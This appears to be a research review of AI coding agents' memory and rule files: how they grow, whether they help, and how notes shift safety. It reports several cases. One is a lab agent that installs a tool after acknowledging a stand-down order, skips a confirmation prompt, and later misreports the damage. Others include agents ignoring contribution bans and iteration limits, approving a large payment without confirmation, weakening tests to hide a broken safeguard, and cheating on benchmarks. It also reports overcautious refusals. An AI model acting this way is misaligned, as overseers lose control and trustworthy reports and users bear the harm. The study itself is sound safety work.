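In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a concert app with Claude, which could save lessons to disk and read them in later sessions. One part of the app was supposed to check every minute for shows that had started and mark them as live. It never worked, because the database driver returned dates in a format the code didn't expect. The day after an emergency fix, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same bug and, in the same change, removed the fix from the original feature. The next repair left some old code behind, which broke the original feature again.

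By then Meiklejohn's CLAUDE.md had passed 500 lines, with rules such as "No database triggers. EVER." Meiklejohn concluded that the agent was keeping a journal, not learning, and that its memory had prevented no mistakes.

The details support a narrower conclusion. Meiklejohn writes that Claude saved a note after each failure, but also that it saved nothing after the first time it skipped the automatic tests and put changes directly into the live code. So when it did this again days later, it was not ignoring a note. The count of zero is also doubtful, because a mistake that a note prevents leaves no trace. The rule Meiklejohn added after the date bug, "verify runtime behavior, not just code correctness", was not specific to dates. The last repair included four tests that ran both features against a real database, and these would catch the bug whatever the agent remembered.

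Other developers are happier with much the same habit. *Your Agent's Compliments Are a Confession* describes an agent that adds a numbered, dated rule to a file after every correction and reads the file at the start of each session. One of the file's twenty rules forbids the agent to load a publishing script just to test it, because two such tests had posted duplicates on LinkedIn and X, and lists safer ways to check the script. The developer writes that each rule keeps an hour-long failure from happening twice, but gives no count of repeats. Rule 20 suggests that the agent doesn't always apply a rule to similar cases. It concerns a service that started with the wrong version of a program, and the developer calls it the same idea as rule 16, applied to a different tool.

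*Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes* is the most favorable account. Its author keeps dozens of corrections, each with a reason and directions for applying it. One is never to guess a person's name from an email address, because a wrong name in a meeting brief destroys credibility. The agent should look the name up or show only the address. The author also records approaches that worked, reviews every new rule, and checks the collection weekly for contradictions and outdated entries. Corrections became rarer until most sessions needed none. A rule about verifying dates also seemed to make the agent check other facts.

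Users would see this if the agent were learning, but also if the model had improved in the meantime or they had become better at giving instructions. The two satisfied developers store reasons and alternatives with their rules, while many of the rules Meiklejohn quotes have neither. This pattern fits the earlier experiments, but three people with different projects can't establish it.

### What rule files contain

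Larger studies can at least show whether such files are typical. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai et al., 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 78% said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

Yet prohibitions make up a small part of most rule files. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found rule files in 26.3% of them. Language models then sorted the statements in these files. The main figures come from a sample of 992 projects.

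| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one prohibition | 77.8% |
| Prohibitions among a project's directives, on average | 15.8% |
| Directives that give no reason | 74.0% |
| Projects that cite an incident or evidence at least once | 10.8% |

A directive here is any statement with binding force, from a strict rule to a permission. About half of the statements in an average project are rules, and the rest are descriptions, commands and pointers to other documents. Zarzycki found slightly fewer prohibitions in projects where AI does more of the work, the opposite of what we would expect if agents' mistakes were filling these files with prohibitions. However, the measure of AI work misses many contributions.

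People write most of these files, so they may differ from what an agent would write for itself. Public projects may also keep tidier files than a developer working alone would. The sorting is uncertain too, since the models' labels matched each other much more than they matched the one human reviewer's, especially on what a statement was about.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 files from 1,925 projects and found a similar emphasis on practical knowledge. In a sample of 332 files, 75.9% covered testing and 68.1% covered the structure of the software, but only 14.8% covered security. Even a file that seems too restrictive may therefore lack the most important restrictions, those on security.

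### Why the files grow

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read 100 later changes to these files. Sixty-six added instructions, 32 modified them and at most 19 removed any. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. In 52 files with such a rewrite, growth rose from 2.8% per change before it to 4.8% after.

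Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to delete it. Suppose the chance that someone still knows the reason after *a* changes to the file is

ρ(a) = e<sup>−ba</sup>.

The data give b = 0.222, so the chance halves about every three changes and falls to 11% after ten. If people delete an instruction only when they know its reason and can see that it is unnecessary, they delete most instructions early or not at all. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually. A team that adds four instructions with each change would keep about three of them permanently, so the file would grow steadily even if the project's needs stayed the same.

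Old instructions might also survive because they are the good ones, but when Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea, in which weak instructions are removed early, it fitted the data worse. The pattern is still only a correlation, though an experiment supports the earlier explanation. A model had to build up a list of instructions for tasks with hidden requirements, which it could learn about only from incomplete feedback on failures. After 51 rounds, the list was about three times as long as necessary. When the model could attach a comment to each instruction saying why it was there, the list was only 1.4% too long. The comments made the list easier to prune, but the agent that followed the instructions never saw them, and it met 44% of the hidden requirements with either list.

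Limiting the size of one file may just move the text elsewhere. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the main rule file for three agents, it shrank from 3,543 words to 1,927 in a day, while rules moved into other files. The total rule text reached 17,366 words, 3.5 times its length 18 days earlier. A manual cleanup cut it by about a third, but then it began to grow again. Only 23 of the study's 118 failures led to a written rule. Programs fixed another 38, and someone corrected the faulty document or record for the other 57.

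### Limits on length

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps an automatic memory in addition to the CLAUDE.md that developers write. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's main file, which serves as an index to the rest. According to 机器之心, Claude Code's documentation warns that the agent follows longer instruction files less well. Developers can keep the main file short by moving rules elsewhere. *Cortex* (2026) describes rules that Claude Code loads only when it opens a matching type of file, so a rule about databases isn't loaded while the agent works on a web page.

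Evidence for the warning is mixed. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) varied the structure of such files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that length, order and conflicting instructions had no statistically significant effect on how well agents obeyed across the study's 1,650 sessions. A long file can still take more tokens to read and make outdated rules harder for maintainers to notice.

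### Whether rule files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) compared coding agents with and without rule files on two sets of real software problems. A language model had written the files for one set, and the projects' own developers had written them for the other. Neither kind generally raised the success rate, and the files increased costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the project didn't help them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though the study could have missed a benefit of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the file did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

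The files may still be useful despite these results. Many rules are meant to make agents follow a project's conventions, but benchmark tests only check whether the program works. Some rules also guard against mistakes that current agents don't make. Dhuri's checkers looked for particular kinds of bug in code written by four agents and found none, with or without the rule file.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved performance on their own. But rules picked at random did about as well as rules people selected, so the benefit may have come from something other than the knowledge in the rules.

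Agents are least likely to obey a prohibition when obeying it means giving up the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects whose policies banned AI contributions or reserved a step for a human. Without help, no agent withdrew its contribution or handed over the step. This was partly because they rarely opened the relevant policy when nothing directed them to it (12 of 347 runs). But even when the prompt quoted the ban word for word, three agents never complied, and the fourth, running on GPT-5.5, complied 10% of the time. A rule to disclose the use of AI was easier to follow, and two agents complied about 76% of the time when the prompt quoted it. Huang and colleagues found that models broke prohibitions no more often than other rules, but an agent can obey most coding prohibitions and still finish its work.

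Limits on effort can fail in the same way. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports that one Claude Code agent ran for 67 iterations despite a written limit of 30. A comparison system that enforced its limits in software kept its agents within them.

### The agent that installed a tool after being told not to

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a more serious case from a university laboratory where six agents worked together. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. A second agent, which reviewed the others' work, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the message.

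Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the tool and asked for insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning the agent should keep talking. The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and immediately started.

The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed another package for the whole machine, and when a later step failed, it tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. Twelve minutes after the conversation began, the head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop.

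The agent's standing instructions included "Be resourceful before asking" and an instruction to ask first about anything uncertain. No rule covered software installation, and none made the specific order to stand down override the general advice. Cuadros and Maiga call the result a "directive weighting error". On their reading, the thread made resourcefulness seem more relevant, and the general instruction outweighed the specific prohibition. The agent had received and acknowledged the order, so failed delivery can't explain the error.

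The agent may instead have taken "continué" as new permission, or it may be poor at handling conflicting instructions. It was already inclined to install the tool before it saw the thread, and it had unrestricted access to the command line. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that one incident can't separate these causes. They recommend turning such refusals into rules that software enforces. A better note might also have helped. The order recorded the laboratory head's decision against the tool, but not what would have to change to reverse it. If it had required waiting for a security review, the agent could have seen that an enthusiastic thread didn't meet the condition.

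The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a fuller investigation found days later. The main agent first reported that the installation had failed because a required program was missing. It described a breach of policy only under structured questioning. If it had written a lesson straight after the incident, the note might well have explained how to finish the installation.

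## Which kind of learning can be audited, and what each risks

People responsible for an agent need to find out what it has picked up from experience and remove anything harmful. How well they can do this depends partly on how the agent stores that experience.

| Form | Can a reviewer read it? | Test it? | Trace it to its evidence? | Undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | Only with tasks that tempt the agent to break it | If it links to the failure behind it | Yes, by deleting it |
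| Strategy note | Yes | By running tasks with and without it | If it links to the runs behind it | Yes, by deleting it |
| Stored program | Yes, for a reviewer who reads code | Yes, directly, on inputs with known answers | If the harness keeps the runs and tests behind it | Yes, along with anything that depends on it |
| Weight update | No | Only through the model's behavior | To the training data as a whole, rarely to one episode | Only all at once, by removing the adapter or restoring the old weights |

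Prohibitions are harder to test than they may appear from the table. When a prohibition works, nothing happens, so to test it a reviewer has to construct a situation in which the agent would otherwise take the forbidden action. Programs are the easiest to test, because a reviewer can run one without running the agent.

Whether a lesson can be traced depends more on the harness than on the lesson's form, since any written lesson can include a link to its source. Weight updates are the exception because each episode adjusts many of the same weights. Even if a developer keeps all the training data, it is hard to tell which episode produced a given behavior.

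Deleting a note also may not undo all its effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deleted record can survive in summaries the agent made from it. Deletion doesn't reverse what the agent did while following the note, either.

Even a program that passes its tests can do harm in a new setting. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time. About half of these failures came from flaws in the tool, which a code review might catch. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used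 it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

### Readable notes and effective notes

A reviewer can read a note and still not know whether it affects what the agent does. The direct check is to delete the note, rerun the task and compare the two runs.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems by deleting their written lessons, corrupting them, swapping them for irrelevant ones, or replacing the text with meaningless symbols. They made similar changes to raw records of earlier runs. Agents usually did much worse when the raw records were missing or irrelevant, but similar changes to the lessons mostly made little difference. The pattern held for fairly strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though on some knowledge tests the records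 and lessons mattered about equally.

One of their results shows how the check can mislead. ReasoningBank gives its agent only written lessons. Deleting them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols hardly lowered it. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that position, whatever the text was. A better check also tests the agent with an irrelevant note of the same length in place of the real one. If the agent does equally well with either, the content of the real note isn't helping.

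One rerun is rarely enough to measure a note's effect, because agents vary from run to run. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, which introduced the WikiTrace memory system, had an agent without memory retry tasks that it usually solved, and the agent failed 9.7% of them. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time without a note and 60% of the time with it. An experimenter needs about 80 runs with the note and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking 2,000 notes one by one would therefore take about 320,000 runs, so reviewers have to choose which notes to check. Those that affect permissions or irreversible actions seem the best place to start.

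Deleting notes one at a time can also miss an effect. If two notes contain the same instruction, the agent may behave the same way after losing either one.

### Linking each note to the run behind it

WikiTrace lets the agent do some of this checking itself. After each training task, a model writes up to three short lessons and a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and the full trajectory, and the system never rewrites or deletes any of them.

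On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. The agent averaged 90.2 with WikiTrace, 79.5 without memory, and between 80.3 and 81.7 with three existing memory systems. Most of the gain came from the lessons, since an agent with the same lessons but no access to their sources averaged 87.0. The remaining 3.2 points came from the sources and the instruction to consult them.

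WikiTrace also led to fewer failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory: 4.5%, compared with 6.5% when it had only the lessons. The agent failed 9.7% of these tasks when it was simply rerun without memory, so both forms of memory made it more reliable on them.

WikiTrace helped more on some new tasks than on others. In Minecraft crafting tasks with items absent from training, success rose from 56.3% to 81.3%. On a set of simulated everyday apps, success rose by 14.1 points when the tasks used familiar apps but only 3.1 points when they required new ones. The tasks with new apps were also harder on average, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

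#### When the agent went back to the evidence

In the three text-based benchmarks, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Just over a third of these visits followed a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubt about a lesson. In those runs, the agent scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with only the lessons. When it opened a source without such a problem, it scored 3.7 points higher. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent looked for a specific fact after a blocked action.

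In 43% of the runs where the agent opened a source, the source changed the agent's plan, most often by revising a lesson. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agent chose when to open a source and a language model classified its reasons.

#### What failed runs added

Lessons from failed runs helped but also carried more risk. On the crafting benchmark, an agent that had only lessons from failures, without their sources, failed 9.3% of the tasks it usually solved without memory. With the sources available, it failed 7.1%. On a benchmark of science experiments, the figures were 9.4% and 8.9%, a much smaller improvement.

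In one case, a lesson written after a failed crafting attempt mistakenly prohibited a procedure that a lesson from another run recommended. The agent with WikiTrace opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. The agent with only the lessons followed the mistaken one and failed. The correction was possible because an earlier run had used the procedure successfully.

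A link lets someone check a lesson but doesn't make the lesson correct. The study tested whether agents could use the links, not whether human reviewers could. It also put every lesson in the agent's prompt, which won't work once the memory is large.

### What memory products record

Commercial products already offer some of these controls. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service that saves a permanent copy of each version of a note and records who made each change. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which agent and session a note came from.

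Developers can restore an old version by copying its text back, and can remove sensitive text from the history while keeping a record that the change took place. Anthropic's consolidation process, "dreaming", writes its results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the two. Developers can also give an agent read-only access to some notes. Anthropic recommends this wherever the agent doesn't need to write, because anyone who tampers with a memory can influence later sessions.

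Anthropic may delete older versions in the history after 30 days, though it always keeps recent ones, so a developer who discovers a problem after two months may need a copy exported earlier. Someone who knows which session produced a note still has to read the session's record to judge whether it supports the note.

Some forms of memory lack these controls. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simpler option in which developers store the files on their own systems and have to build most of the safeguards themselves. The documentation doesn't describe any version history.

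Researchers have studied how to store and find notes more than how to control them. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent memory, some under more than one heading.

| Subject | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| What authorizes it to influence an action | 72 | 17% |
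| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling it back | 27 | 6% |

None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues searched deliberately for work on governance, so such work is probably overrepresented in their collection. They call their figures estimates within the scope of their search. Interest in governance is growing, and the share of works that addressed forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

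### When ordinary experience weakens safe behavior

An agent can become less safe by learning from harmless work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write notes on its strategies. Before it had any notes, the agent refused 99.4% of a set of requests for harmful code. With its notes in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

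In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all seven models they tested carried out more harmful tasks when given experience from harmless ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of a set of harmful browser tasks without experience and 51% with it. When the researchers replaced the experience with equally long additions to the model's instructions, it carried out 38%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. They think this happens because records of completed work show an agent how to continue, but rarely when to stop.

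Newer models have this problem too. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users ask agents to do small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent then wrote a note. In a new session, the agent was given a high-stakes task where checking the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking on tasks from everyday life.

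| Model | No memory | Record of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later had to apply a payment setting that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the note, it never applied the setting in ten runs. With the note, it applied it every time and didn't mention the account. The note reads like a prohibition, but it forbids a safety check, so obeying it made the agent less restricted.

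Notes usually did more harm than the full record, probably because they left out the circumstances. A language model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than what the user had said. But reading the notes would not have reliably revealed which ones were dangerous. In one comparison, notes the model rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

A correct procedure can cause similar trouble. In another experiment, agents correctly repaired outdated software tests and took notes. They were then given a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken. In 82% of runs after ten repairs, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. In one case, the fault gave unknown users an administrator's rights.

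Stronger models weren't consistently safer. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19%.

The content of the notes may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that agents often ignore written lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that many of the lessons were too vague to guide behavior. An instruction not to ask for confirmation, by contrast, is easy to apply anywhere. Specific, confident notes may therefore be both the most useful and the most dangerous.

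Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in real use. They also loaded every note automatically, and five of their six models were Claude models.

### Prohibitions that reassure but do not bind

The agents in these payment and deletion tests had a standing instruction to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. In most of Sonnet 4.6's runs, a note about a minor chore outweighed that instruction, which a reviewer reading the prompt would have seen as a sensible safeguard.

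Earlier evidence supports this. Even the best coding model in Huang and colleagues' tests broke more than a fifth of the rules that went against its defaults, and the laboratory agent acknowledged an order to stand down, then installed the tool anyway.

A safety rule can also disappear during a long task. When the conversation outgrows the context, the harness often compresses it, keeping what seems relevant to the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, notes that nothing makes such compression keep a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. A reviewer may find the rule file complete even though the model's context no longer contains the rule.

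A list of prohibitions is therefore evidence of which actions the developer or the agent tried to prevent. To learn whether the list prevents those actions, a reviewer has to test the agent in situations where it is more likely to take them, or use software that blocks them, as ContextCov does.

### Caution that spreads too far

Storing refusals can reverse some of the damage from experience, but it can also make agents less useful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents accumulate experience from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. When the memory contained only successful attempts at the harmful tasks, agents became steadily less safe. Adding refusals largely stopped the decline, but agents then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse those too. Dai and Wang's guardrails similarly led agents to give up safe work in almost a fifth of runs.

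Excessive caution can arise without a refusal. Liang and colleagues also had users describe how uncritical feedback, such as praise for work that later failed an exam, had hurt them. Agents took notes on these conversations and then reviewed sound arguments by the same user. Without notes, the agents claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With notes, Sonnet 5 claimed flaws in 65% and Fable 5 in 54%. Fable 5 had largely resisted the notes about skipping confirmation, so a model can handle one kind of note well and another badly.

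An audit that counts only unsafe actions will miss prohibitions that are too broad, since an agent that refuses everything never does anything unsafe. Any test of a new prohibition should therefore include legitimate work that resembles the forbidden action.

### The agent that was tested and the agent in use

Evaluating an agent before release shows how it behaves with the memory it has at that time. If the memory is empty, the evaluation may underestimate what the agent will be able to do later. WikiTrace's agent gained 25 percentage points on crafting tasks with unfamiliar items without any change to its weights. None of these studies measured whether notes also improve dangerous abilities, but there is no obvious reason they would improve only harmless ones.

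Safety can also change after release, sometimes suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behavior stayed stable through round 50, so a developer who checked it then would have found nothing wrong. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe responses had jumped.

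Gradual decline is hard to catch because each loss can be too small to notice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance in each round of changes. After 50 rounds, the system keeps only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%, of its original compliance. This calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, but real losses may stop early or speed up.

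Developers can narrow the gap by repeating the release tests on a copy of the agent, once with its current memory and once with its memory wiped. The difference between the results shows what the notes have changed. Testing at fixed intervals may be too slow. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the broken safeguards after repairing a single outdated test. It may be better to repeat the tests whenever the agent writes a note that affects permissions, checks or refusals.

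### Whether the most general learning is the hardest to inspect

In Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, only trained weights clearly helped with unfamiliar rules, and nobody can read weights. If this holds generally, developers who want agents that learn broadly will have to accept learning they can't inspect.

Stored programs are a partial counterexample to the trade-off. A reviewer can read and run them, and on familiar puzzles they worked at least as well as trained weights, but they didn't help much with unfamiliar rules. WikiTrace further weakens the case for the trade-off. Its lessons are plain text, and they helped the agent craft items it had never made, although those tasks shared their basic rules with the old ones. The trade-off is therefore best supported for new tasks that have little in common with earlier ones, and the evidence there comes mainly from one benchmark.

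The other reply is that developers can test weights without reading them. Shao and colleagues tracked two small models that trained themselves on coding problems they had generated. They ran a standard safety test every ten training steps for 200 steps and found that safety declined as training went on. Behavioral tests also showed that another self-trained agent, which operated a computer, carried out some harmful instructions it had refused before training.

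However, a test detects only the kinds of behavior its designer thought to include. Detecting a problem also doesn't fix it. After one model had trained itself, extra safety training raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the self-training.

Notes also need behavioral tests, since narrow-looking notes led to unsafe actions. Their main advantage over weights may be that when a test fails, a developer can remove notes one at a time until the problem goes away, and keep the rest. With a weight update, the developer usually has to discard everything the model learned from it or train the model again.

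### The EU's rules on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not most coding assistants.

Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that writes a mistaken lesson, acts on it and then learns from the results creates this kind of feedback loop.

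Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore specify in advance what an agent may learn, but would find it hard to specify every lesson the agent might write to memory.

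The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates apply unless that postponement has become law.

The Act doesn't state whether notes outside the weights count as learning, but the case that they do is fairly strong. These articles regulate AI systems, which include more than the model, and they don't mention weights. The Act's preamble describes adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system to "change while in use", which fits an agent whose notes alter its behavior. Excluding notes would also leave out much of the risk that Article 15 addresses, because a biased note can feed back into later decisions just as a biased weight update can. A provider could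 still argue, much as Xu, Dai and Zhang do, that an agent with fixed weights only looks things up.
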